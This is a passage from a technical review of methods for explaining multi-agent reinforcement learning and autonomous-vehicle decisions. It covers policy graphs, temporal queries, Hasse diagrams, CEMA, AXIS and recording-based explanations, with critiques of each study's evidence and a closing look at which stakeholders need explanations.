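- **Why didn't you do *a* here?** It finds similar nodes where *a* is the most likely action and lists the predicates that differ.

In one case, the researchers asked why an agent holding a dish hadn't moved up. The program replied that the agent would have moved left. It also gave a similar situation, with the nearest soup above the agent, in which the agent would have moved up. A person can guess from this that the agent was heading for the soup. The researchers concede that such output is "arguably not an explanation", though it may help someone to find one.

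The researchers tested the graphs by using them to build copies of the agents, which then played the game. One kind of copy always took the most common action at its current node, and the other picked actions at random according to the recorded probabilities. In two kitchens the first kind consistently earned more than the original agent. In a third it could not function, while the second kind did almost as well as the original, so the researchers recommend the second kind for explanations. In most kitchens the copies did not need predicates about the partner. But in one kitchen the agents had to cooperate because each side lacked something they needed, and there the copies did well only if the graph included the partner's position. A graph of car A without a predicate for B would probably fail in the same way at the ramp.

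As with decision trees, a copy that earns as much reward as the original may still act differently. The same paper describes an earlier test on a single agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent succeeded in 78.65 per cent of attempts and its graph-based copy in 78.16 per cent, but the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26.

### Questioning a centrally controlled team

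*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) builds a single graph for a whole team. Each node combines the predicates of all the agents, and each edge is a joint action. In the paper's main example, a drone and two ground vehicles must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Six predicates produce a graph with 63 nodes and 577 edges, which is too large for a person to take in.

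Their program summarises the graph by finding the most probable path from the start to the completion of all the tasks. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the program gives each step of probability $P$ a length of $-\log P$ and looks for the shortest path. For example, two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 make a longer path than two steps of 0.7, because their combined probability is 0.45 rather than 0.49.

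The program then keeps only the moments when a robot finished a task. In the example, this reduces an eight-node path to a three-column chart: the drone and a ground vehicle rescue the victim, the two ground vehicles remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire.

The chart is easy to read, but even its most probable path may be uncommon. If each of the path's seven steps had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path in about one run in five.

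To answer questions about a team's behaviour, Boggess and colleagues adapted a method that Hayes and Shah had developed for single robots. Given the question "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program separates the nodes where the drone rescues the victim from those where it doesn't. It then uses Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, to find a short rule that distinguishes the two groups. A template turns the rule into a sentence.

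This method produced poor answers when applied directly to a team. One was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that vehicle does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer leaves out that the drone needs a ground vehicle's help. The method was also slow, because each extra condition roughly triples the work in the worst case. For the larger teams, it had not finished after an hour.

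Boggess and colleagues therefore added filters that keep only the relevant agents, predicates and joint actions. With the filters, the program answered every question within four seconds, even for 19 warehouse robots. A typical answer was that robot III rescues the victim when robot III and either robot I or robot II detect the victim.

However, the filters rely on human knowledge of which tasks require cooperation, so when the answer mentions a partner, some of that information comes from the person who set up the filter. The filter also counts a moment as a rescue only if the drone and a ground vehicle both act. If the drone often tried to rescue the victim alone and failed, the filtered answer would omit this fault, while the unfiltered method might reveal it.

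The researchers tested both kinds of explanation with 116 people. Participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. They got 5.2 of 6 right with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They rated the filtered answers higher than the unfiltered ones on all seven scales, including trust, but rated the charts significantly higher than the animations only for completeness.

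### Why not in this order?

Some questions concern a whole sequence of tasks. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, handle such questions in four steps:

1. The program builds a graph whose nodes record which robots have completed which tasks.
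2. It translates the user's plan into a logical formula. For three tasks $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$, this is

$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond\,\tau_3))\big]$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $P_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". PRISM, the program that Farooq and Iqbal used to check their drones, searches the graph for a path that fits.

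3. If there is no such path, the program runs more simulations. It starts them from the nodes that match the plan furthest, and among those it prefers the ones with the fewest recordings.
4. If the plan still doesn't fit, the program finds the first task that fails, compares the nodes where robots complete this task with the others, and reports what is missing. It then corrects the plan and repeats the check until it has dealt with every failure.

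In one example, the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim, then robots II and III to fight the fire. The obstacle step fails first, because in the recordings the robots had always put out the fire before removing the obstacle. The program reports this and moves the fire step to the start of the plan. The rescue step then fails, because robot I needs robot III's help. After the program adds robot III to that step, the plan matches a recorded path.

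A "no" from this method is uncertain because the program may not have run enough simulations. In the experiments, it ran ten extra simulations of up to 50 steps. If the robots follow the user's plan in one simulation out of a hundred, ten simulations would miss the plan 90 per cent of the time. Boggess and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on running enough simulations.

The proof that a "yes" is always correct has a gap. It relies on every edge in the graph coming from a recorded event, but a path can join edges from different runs. Suppose that in one run the robots rescued the victim, put out the fire and then got stuck. In another, they put out the fire, rescued the victim and removed the obstacle. If the same robots did each task, both runs pass through the same node after two tasks, because the node doesn't record the order. The graph then contains a path for victim, fire,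 obstacle, even though the robots never completed the tasks in that order. To confirm a "yes", an engineer would need a complete run that follows the plan.

In a study with 88 people, participants saw why one plan had failed and judged whether another would work. With the new explanations, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.6 with explanations that Boggess and colleagues had adapted from a single-agent method. Much of this difference arose because the single-agent method reported only the first failure, and the researchers note that one question could not be answered correctly without the second. Participants rated the new explanations as more satisfying and easier to understand, but the difference in trust was not significant. The researchers suggest that a list of missing conditions does little to help people judge how trustworthy a robot team is.

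### When nobody recorded the order

Both papers assume that one policy controls the whole team and observes everything. Cars on a road, however, act separately, and each keeps its own record. In their 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues assume that the agents have no shared clock, so it may be impossible to tell which of two agents finished its task first.

Suppose two robots return from a mission with these lists:

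- Robot 1 removed the obstacle, checked the stairs and rescued the victim.
- Robot 2 put out the fire and rescued the victim.

The program combines the lists into a Hasse diagram, a chart that has an arrow from one task to another only if the first is certain to have come earlier. It starts with robot 1's list and adds a node for each task, with an arrow from each task to the next. From robot 2's list, it adds a node for the fire. The victim already has a node, so the program adds robot 2's name to it and draws an arrow from the fire. The result has two branches that meet at the victim:

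$$\text{start} \to \text{obstacle (1)} \to \text{stairs (1)} \to \text{victim (1, 2)}$$

$$\text{start} \to \text{fire (2)} \to \text{victim (1, 2)}$$

Finally, the program deletes any arrow that repeats what other arrows show. If robot 3 had helped with the obstacle and then with the victim, a direct arrow would link the two. The program would remove it, because the arrows through the stairs already show that the obstacle comes before the victim.

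Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never contradicts the order in which any agent did its tasks, and that each agent's full task list appears along some path. The diagram is therefore a faithful record of one run, but the proof does not cover why the agents did the tasks in that order.

### "Must" and "may"

In this diagram, arrows lead from the obstacle to the stairs, so the obstacle certainly came first. No arrows lead from the fire to the stairs or back, so robot 2 may have put out the fire before or after robot 1 checked the stairs. When someone asks "When does robot 1 check the stairs?", the program treats the obstacle as a certain condition and the fire as a possible one.

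The program compares several runs to find out which conditions to mention. Suppose that in a second run robot 2 also opened a door before it put out the fire. The table shows which tasks were complete (1) or incomplete (0) at each point before the rescue. An asterisk marks a task whose order is unknown. The program counts these tasks as complete to avoid leaving out a condition that might matter.

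| Point in the diagram | Obstacle removed | Fire out | Door open | Robot 1 checks the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fire, first run | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Door, second run | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fire, second run | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Stairs, first run | 1 | 1* | 0 | Yes |
| Stairs, second run | 1 | 1* | 1* | Yes |

Quine-McCluskey minimisation merges "yes" rows that differ in a single column. The last two rows differ only in the door, so it drops the door and merges them into "obstacle removed, fire out". It has to keep both of these conditions, because "obstacle removed" alone also fits the second row and "fire out" alone also fits the third and fifth, where the answer is no. The template then gives the answer, "For robot 1 to check the stairs, the obstacle must be removed. Additionally, the fire may need to be put out."

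"Must" means that the obstacle always came first in the recordings, perhaps only because it was closer. "May" could mean either that the fire is irrelevant to the stairs or that it blocked them until robot 2 put it out. The second case is real cooperation, but the robots' lists don't show it because they have no task in common at that point.

The ramp example has the same problem. If B's list contains "open a gap" and A's contains "merge", the two tasks are unordered, and the answer is that B *may* need to open a gap. If the engineers define the merge as a joint task that also appears on B's list, the gap comes before it and the answer is that B *must* open one, even though the cars behave identically in both cases. Accurate shared timestamps would also show the order within each run, but not whether A depended on the gap.

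For the question "What do the agents do after this task?", the program lists the tasks that come directly after it as certain and those with no set order relative to it as possible. In the first run, the answer for the stairs would be that the robots rescue the victim next and may put out the fire. But over many runs, the program lists a task as certain if it came next in even one of them. A task can also end up in both lists. For a warehouse test with 19 tasks, the appendix of Boggess and colleagues reports nine certain and eleven possible follow-ups, so at least one task must have been in both.

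### Smaller diagrams, but one per run

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds, where agents move between squares and mostly see only one square in each direction. For comparison, they adapted a single-agent method to draw a separate graph for each agent, showing all of that agent's task sequences over 100 runs. The table gives the results for the largest version of each world. The last three columns count the conditions in the answer to a "when" question.

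| World | Hasse diagram: nodes, edges | Separate graphs: nodes, edges | "Must" | "May" | Conditions from separate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 9 agents, 7 tasks | 8, 7.88 | 534, 525 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging, 9 agents, 9 tasks | 10, 10.83 | 723, 714 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, 19 tasks | 20, 19 | 1,274, 1,270 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates, 7 agents, 6 tasks | 7, 6 | 265, 258 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

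The diagrams are far smaller, partly because each covers a single run while the separate graphs cover a hundred. In search and rescue, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, which together would have about 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the separate graphs. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a forecast of what the team will do, but in this case each diagram occurred only once. They point out that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of edges. The number of edges is a poor measure of similarity, however, because two diagrams can have the same number and completely different orders of tasks.

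The warehouse answer shows how the method can fail. The robots worked so independently that the program could not identify any condition as definitely necessary, and instead listed 153 that might be. The list accurately reflects the records, but no one could use it to predict what the robots will do. In a smaller warehouse with three robots and four tasks, where each robot had also trained separately, the answer contained only two conditions, both uncertain.

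### What readers could do with the answers

Twenty people took part in a study of the summaries. They saw the three most frequent plans, each converted from a Hasse diagram into a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. On average, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they used the separate graphs. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but trust and the other five ratings did not differ significantly.

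The answers may be better partly because separate graphs can mislead. Suppose that in 100 runs at the ramp, A accelerates and B yields 45 times, A waits and B holds its speed 45 times, and A accelerates while B holds its speed 10 times. A's most common action is to accelerate and B's is to hold its speed, each in 55 runs. A reader comparing the two graphs could conclude that a near-collision is the typical outcome, although it happened in only 10 runs. A summary of the joint behaviour avoids this mistake.

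A second study tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions with 21 people. Participants did much better with the new answers than with the older method's on all three question types, and rated them higher on all seven scales, including trust. Some of the questions came close to testing reading comprehension. In one example, the explanation listed two tasks that would follow and one that might, and participants had to select all the tasks that could follow. The older method never lists tasks that only might follow, so people who relied on it could not have identified them. This is good evidence that readers understand "may" and can use it. The higher trust ratings are harder to interpret because the study did not vary the robots' reliability, so it could not show whether the extra trust was justified.

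These studies still provide better evidence than ratings alone. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) condensed 254 steps of a StarCraft battle into a table of 26 phases, such as "move north" and "attack enemy 2". Viewers who compared videos with and without such explanations mostly agreed that the explanations were clear and useful (87 per cent overall agreement in a simple battle and 83 per cent in a harder one). But no one asked them to predict anything, so the study can't show whether they understood the team's strategy or only liked the presentation.

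Boggess and colleagues recruited participants for all their studies through university mailing lists. In the two most recent studies, the participants' average ages were about 23 and 24. An accident investigator would have more experience and more at stake, and would probably ask questions that the three templates don't cover.

### Patterns in behaviour

As with concept bottlenecks, someone has to define the tasks and predicates in advance. This is fairly easy in a grid world, where a fire is either burning or out and a robot receives a reward when it finishes a task. Merging has no such natural units, so an engineer would have to decide when a gap counts as long and whether B is "yielding" or just driving slowly. Researchers have nevertheless begun to build policy graphs from driving data. Answers can't mention the lorry behind B unless someone has defined a predicate for it.

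Even with good predicates, the answers describe patterns in what the agents did, not what their networks computed. If a robot always checks the stairs after the obstacle is gone, its network may be responding to the obstacle, the robot's position or the time since the start. The recordings fit all three explanations, so an engineer would have to rerun the simulation without the obstacle to see whether the obstacle matters.

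## Why did the car do that, given what the other cars were doing?

Rerunning a scene with something changed can separate a cause from a coincidence, but someone has to choose what to change. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which automates this for driving. CEMA rewinds the traffic, simulates a hundred ways it could unfold, and compares the versions in which the car still acts as it did with those in which it doesn't.

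### Rewinding a lane change

In one simulated scene, a blue self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. An orange car cuts in from the left and slows down to turn right at a junction. The blue car moves to the left lane, and a passenger wants to know why.

The blue car has no policy network. A planner called IGP2 drives it by predicting where the other cars are heading, simulating its own possible manoeuvres and picking the most rewarding. The reward has separate components for travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination. CEMA then works in four steps:

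1. The researchers translate the question by hand into a code for the action, here a change to the left lane.
2. CEMA rewinds the scene. To find the blue car's own reasons, it goes back to just before the lane change. To find causes in the traffic, it goes back to the start of the blue car's previous action, before the orange car cut in.
3. It simulates 100 continuations. In each one it draws a destination and a path for every other car from IGP2's predictions, and the blue car plans afresh.
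4. It records whether the blue car changed lanes ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$), the components of its reward $r$, and simple features of each car's behaviour, such as "slower than the blue car".

If IGP2 is almost certain what the orange car will do, the simulations will hardly differ. CEMA therefore evens out the predictions a little. If a car has $d$ possible behaviours and behaviour $i$ has probability $\theta_i$, the new probability is

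$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in the main tests, probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 become 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08.

### The car's goals and the other cars' behaviour

A reason drawn from the car's goals says what the action was for. CEMA finds it by comparing the average rewards with and without the action:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y = 0]$$

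Suppose the blue car changes lanes in 60 of the 100 simulations. In those 60, it reaches its destination in 12 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds in the other 40. If the reward subtracts one point per second, the difference for time is $-12 - (-17) = 5$. Changing lanes also loses 0.3 points for sideways acceleration, and neither choice leads to a collision. Time has the largest difference, so the answer is "It will decrease the time to goal." The ranking depends on how the designers scale the components. If the reward subtracted one point per minute instead, the difference for time would be 0.08 and sideways acceleration would come first.

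Saving time would explain almost any overtaking manoeuvre, so an investigator also needs to know what in the traffic made this one worthwhile. For that, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from the features $f_k$ whether the blue car changes lanes:

$$\ln \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = b + \sum_k w_k f_k$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ goes together with the lane change. Suppose the simulations came out like this:

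| Orange car | Simulations | Blue car changes lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than the blue car | 50 | 48 |
| Not slower | 50 | 12 |

If this were the only feature, its weight would be $\ln(48/2) - \ln(12/38)$, or about 4.3. The speed of a distant car would have a weight of zero if it made no difference. CEMA fits all the features together, once for the period before the lane change and once for the period from its start on. A sentence generator then turns the top-ranked features into "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us" and, if the passenger asks for more detail, "It will decelerate and turn right."

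This ranking follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, in which people imagine similar situations and pick the factor that most often accompanies the outcome. The lane change also required a left lane, but every simulation has one, so it gets no weight.

### Four scenes and up to twenty cars

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout and a left turn into a queue of traffic. In all four, the causes CEMA selected agreed with explanations that IGP2's developers had published. This is a sensible check because the developers know how their planner decides, but it covers only four scenes, and some of the developers also worked on CEMA.

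The left turn most resembles car A's merge. A car on the main road stops short of the junction instead of closing up to the queue, and the blue car pulls out in front of it. CEMA's explanation is that the blue car pulled out because the other car stopped. If the other car had gone straight on, the blue car would have slowed down and given way.

To test whether irrelevant cars would change CEMA's results, the researchers filled the lane-change scene with 20 cars, which produced 180 features. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. It also did so in the other scenes, two of which had 16 cars, while the roundabout had room for only a few. The researchers placed the extra cars so that the blue car would act as before. The test therefore shows that CEMA can disregard irrelevant cars, but not that it can identify causes when twenty cars all affect one another.

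### What people made of the explanations

For comparison, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch animations of the scenes and explain the car's behaviour. They kept 25 of the best explanations for each scene and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated samples of ten explanations from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that the car itself had produced them.

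The published coefficients imply the following average ratings, for people with no experience of automated driving:

| | CEMA | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations marked | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No marking | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Without the marking, the two sources received similar ratings, which supports the claim that CEMA's explanations are about as good as those of careful laypeople. The paper's text also reports that CEMA scored significantly higher when its explanations were unmarked, but the coefficients indicate that marking them raised their ratings.

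The evidence on trust comes from an experiment and a correlation. In the experiment, a random half of the participants answered nine questions about trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the rest answered them afterwards. The second group's trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale. Everyone saw a mixture of CEMA's and human explanations, so we cannot attribute the difference to CEMA. If the first group had not yet watched the animations either, part of the difference may come from seeing a car drive without crashing.

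The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the analysis treats each person's nine answers as if nine different people had given them. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars will probably give low scores on most questions, so the true uncertainty is larger and the effect could be due to chance.

The correlation is stronger. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted self-driving cars more, with a coefficient of 0.35, while their ratings of the human explanations weren't significantly related to trust. But opinions of CEMA weren't randomly assigned, and people who already trust such cars may rate explanations that justify the cars' actions more generously. Half of the participants stated their trust before reading any explanations, so their liking the explanations can't have caused it.

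Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* that the work on CEMA did not sufficiently address calibrated trust, and that the goal is for people to know when to trust a system and when not to.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

CEMA samples alternatives at random and needs hand-coded questions. The group's next method, AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), gives both jobs to a language model. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let the model send four kinds of request to a driving simulator:

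| Request | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add | Places another car in the scene, with a start and a destination |
| remove | Takes a car out from the beginning |
| whatif | Makes a car carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time |
| what | Reports what a car was doing at a given time |

The language model receives the question and a description of the scene in text. It makes a request, reads the result and drafts an explanation, then repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it determines that it has enough information. It then writes a final answer from the information it has gathered.

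In the lane-change scene, GPT-4.1 without the simulator generated an incorrect explanation, that the blue car moved because the orange car had created space. With AXIS, its explanation included the risk of conflict with the orange car. DeepSeek-V3's explanation also included results from its experiments, in which the blue car had to slow down when it stayed in its lane, and kept its lane when the orange car did not merge. An engineer can check such statements against the simulator's output. These experiments also provide more direct evidence than CEMA's correlations, because they involve deliberately changing one car's behaviour.

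The researchers used ten scenes with up to five cars. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the results instead of people. It scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one by the researchers. After reading the explanation, it also tried to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. The table shows the scores without and with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
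|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose by at least 7.7 per cent for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the explanation from the round that Claude had scored highest for correctness and preference, while the language model on its own got one attempt. This selection would probably produce some improvement even if the simulator added nothing.

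The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 per cent means three more correct answers. Without an explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent of the time. It did slightly worse on both when given DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

AXIS did worst in the scenes where an investigator would most need it. In two scenes another driver behaved irrationally, but the language models mostly treated every driver as following the rules and never used the simulator to make a car break them. In three scenes a vehicle was hidden from view. Although the instructions mentioned this possibility, the models either missed the hidden vehicle's influence or treated every other car as hidden. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the ramp example, the same failure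 would leave the lorry behind car B out of the explanation.

### Explanations from recorded drives

CEMA and AXIS both need a simulator, but *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) uses only recordings. It builds a policy graph from 830 drives of about 20 seconds each in nuScenes, a collection of city driving data. Each moment is described by eleven predicates, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead.

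The researchers then define each desire $d$ as a set of situations $S_d$ and the actions $A_d$ that fulfil it there. To let a pedestrian cross, for example, the car has to brake or stop when there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead. The intention $I_d(s)$ is the total probability of all paths through the graph from situation $s$ to fulfilling the desire. Suppose a car in situation $s$ brakes for the pedestrian immediately in half the recordings, and in another 30 per cent it first moves to a situation from which it brakes with probability 0.8. The intention is then $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. The program attributes an intention whenever this value reaches 0.5.

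By this measure, the car had some recognisable intention 75.7 per cent of the time, mostly to keep its lane, and its average probability of fulfilling that intention was 92.0 per cent. The program only counts intentions with a value of at least 0.5, so the second figure could not have been below 50 per cent and is less impressive than it sounds.

The method can produce poor explanations. In one scene, the car was moving into a lane on its left and braked when another car pushed in without signalling. When the researchers asked why, the program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a crash, but nobody had defined avoiding a crash as a desire. Readers can at least tell from the tiny increase that the explanation is poor.

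The graph was more useful for finding faults in the data. An intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre, and the researchers traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map. Montese and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with users. They also leave the intentions of other road users for future work, so the graph can record that an object was ahead but not that its driver was about to cut in.

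*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) uses recordings and simulation to explain human drivers' decisions. For a given decision, the program simulates the driver's alternatives and estimates how much weight the driver gave to speed, distance, lane changes and avoiding impacts. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the recorded traffic and once with another car acting differently. If the plans differ enough, it reports a causal link between the other car's action and the driver's decision.

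In one recording, a car joined a motorway just after a car in the target lane had accelerated. The program found that without this acceleration, the merging driver would have had to slow down or risk a collision. For 115 other motorway scenes, the researchers assumed that any two cars close together in a lane influenced each other. The program found up to 83.5 per cent of these assumed links at thresholds above zero. In another scene, it reported a plausible link for a nonsensical reason: a car drove off the road in both simulated versions.

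### Who was driving?

None of these methods has explained a policy learned by MARL:

| Method | What drove the explained car | What it uses for alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA | The IGP2 planner | IGP2's predictions of other cars |
| AXIS | The IGP2 planner | A simulator based on IGP2 |
| Intention-aware policy graphs | An unknown driver in recordings | Paths found in the recordings |
| Howard and colleagues | Human drivers in recordings | A planner with estimated motives |

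An earlier version of the AXIS paper (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most simulators for training multi-agent policies would also work, as long as researchers can override an agent's actions. Such a simulator would help with cars A and B from the ramp example because it would contain B's actual policy. Engineers could then measure how often B yields and find the 95 per cent value that is only implicit in A's weights.

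Explanations based on goals would become less certain. IGP2 compares expected rewards when it chooses a manoeuvre, so "to save time" can describe its actual calculation. A trained network uses the reward only during training. For A, the same phrase would describe what merging achieves, and an engineer would still have to show that A responds to the time saved.

Learned policies that react to each other also make CEMA's correlations harder to interpret. Suppose B slows down only once A starts to accelerate. Across the simulations, B's slowing would correlate almost perfectly with A's merging, and CEMA could rank it as the main cause even though A accelerated first. The timing would not rule this out, because CEMA's later time period includes everything that happens after the action begins. An engineer could check with a whatif request that makes B hold its speed. If A still starts to accelerate,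 B's slowing did not cause A to start.

### How would the other drivers have reacted?

Any statement about what would have happened is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the other drivers. Suppose A waits on the ramp, and the simulated drivers yield only half the time. The explanation would be that merging was too dangerous. If real drivers yield 95 per cent of the time, merging was the better choice and the explanation is wrong for real traffic.

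The explanation may still be right about A. If A is a planner that uses the same simulator to decide, it did reject the merge for this reason, and the explanation reveals the planner's mistake. If A is a trained network, it did not use the simulator to decide, so the explanation could be wrong about A as well.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA with worse predictions by raising $\alpha$ from 0 to about 32, at which point all the behaviours predicted for a car are almost equally likely. The ranking of causes hardly changed, so CEMA tolerates wrong probabilities. But the list of possible behaviours stayed the same, and the test could not show what happens if that list omits the driver's real behaviour or if the simulated driver reacts wrongly to the blue car.

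Such reactions are difficult to learn from recordings. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, took 2,636 recorded scenes and made the self-driving car depart from what it had originally done, for example by turning a different way, while each of six learned traffic models controlled the surrounding cars. When TrajTok, one of the best models, controlled every vehicle, the self-driving car had 0.0099 collisions per scene with other cars. When the self-driving car departed from the recording, this rose to 0.1407, about 14 times as many. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose departures that forced the other cars to react, and replaying the recorded traffic without any reactions produced 0.98 collisions per scene. Even so, in a noticeable share of scenes, someone using TrajTok to explain the self-driving car's choice could blame the alternative for a crash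 that a human driver would have avoided.

An investigator can't assume that a simulator's cars will react well just because its traffic resembles recorded traffic. The model CTG matched the recordings better than MTR did, but had over four times as many collisions when the self-driving car departed from them. *Remove* requests carry a similar risk. *CausalAgents* (2022) found that most of the path-prediction models it tested were sensitive to removing cars that had no influence on the self-driving car. The effect on prediction error was usually under 10 centimetres but sometimes reached 8 metres, which is enough to make an irrelevant car look like a cause.

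More recordings of ordinary traffic won't solve this, because each shows only how drivers responded to what the car actually did. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls this arguably the most fundamental challenge for multi-agent traffic models, and suggests collecting data from deliberate interventions or explicitly modelling the causes of drivers' responses. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates driving video, had no true responses to compare the model's with, so it asked people which responses looked more appropriate. They preferred the model's in 96 per cent of comparisons, though a response that looks appropriate may not be what a driver would have done.

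An engineer can test whether B's speed affected A's decision by perturbing A's recorded observations, without a model of other drivers. The engineer needs such a model only to simulate what would have happened if A had decided differently, and could repeat that simulation with cautious, average and aggressive versions of B. If merging is dangerous only with the aggressive version, the explanation should include that condition.

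## What must an autonomous vehicle be able to explain, and to whom?

An engineer can compare many simulated versions of a merge. A passenger whose car has just braked hard wants one sentence, and a court may want an account that other experts can check months later. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, divide the people who might need an explanation into three classes:

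- end-users and the public, including passengers, people who may have to take over the driving, pedestrians and other drivers
- developers and technicians
- regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers

Researchers have mostly designed explanations for road users and technical staff. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviewed 135 papers, and only 67 specified who the explanations were for. The audience was drivers in 32 papers, passengers in 8, both in 7, pedestrians in 16 and other vehicles in 4. The other 68 papers were apparently meant for technical readers. None of the 67 named an investigator, insurer or regulator, although a regulator can take a whole fleet off the road.

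The explanations people in a car need depend on how much of the driving they do. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues suggest that the need may be greatest at intermediate levels of automation, where a driver has to supervise the car or take over from it. A driver who gets only a request to take over may not know how serious the situation is. In a fully automated car, where passengers can't intervene, explanations mainly help them feel comfortable and trust the car. The review also cites a study in which people saw more need for an explanation after a near-crash or an emergency than during ordinary driving, so comments on every lane change would mostly be unnecessary.

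*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports a study of 101 people on what passengers need in different driving scenarios. Omeiza argues that explanations for passengers should name causes in terms a layperson can understand. Heat maps don't do this, because showing which parts of the input most influenced a network hardly gives a passenger a clear message to act on.

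### One merge, six questions

Suppose cars A and B meet at the ramp again, but this time different companies made them. B slows down and A accelerates towards the gap, but then B stops slowing because a lorry is close behind it. Both cars brake hard. They don't touch, but a passenger in A hurts their neck.

| Who asks | Question | Useful detail | Form and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in A | Why did we brake, and are we safe now? | "The other car stopped making room. We're waiting for the next gap." | One or two spoken sentences, as soon as A is under control |
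| Lorry driver behind B | What will B do next? | B is braking and staying in its lane | Brake lights, before the driver has to react |
| Engineer | Which input or training fault led A to accelerate? | A's inputs, its scores for each action, and how the scores change if B holds its speed | Logs and simulations, within days |
| Investigator | What happened, in what order, and what would have prevented it? | A single timeline for both cars and the lorry, with evidence for each cause | Written report, after weeks or months |
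| Insurer | Who was in control, and who has to pay? | Whether the automation was on, when each car braked, and whether either had a known fault | Reliable records, when the passenger makes a claim |
| Regulator | Does A merge safely and lawfully in general? | How often A brakes hard per thousand merges, by traffic and weather | Regular reports, and a prompt one after a serious event |

The answer given to the passenger leaves out the lorry, which A's sensors may never have detected. That answer is fine for a passenger, but an investigator who relied on it alone would blame B for a decision that may have prevented a rear-end collision. The engineer may find that all of A's inputs were accurate and that the fault lay in its training, which included only cars that nearly always yielded.

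A short answer still has to be true. If A had braked because its radar misidentified a road sign as a car, telling the passenger that B had stopped making room would be reassuring but false. It could also mislead an investigator who later read it in the car's log.

A company may also have a remote operator who decides whether A can continue. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that remote operators face no physical danger but are still legally responsible and under stress. The operator would need more detail than the passenger and would need it within seconds.

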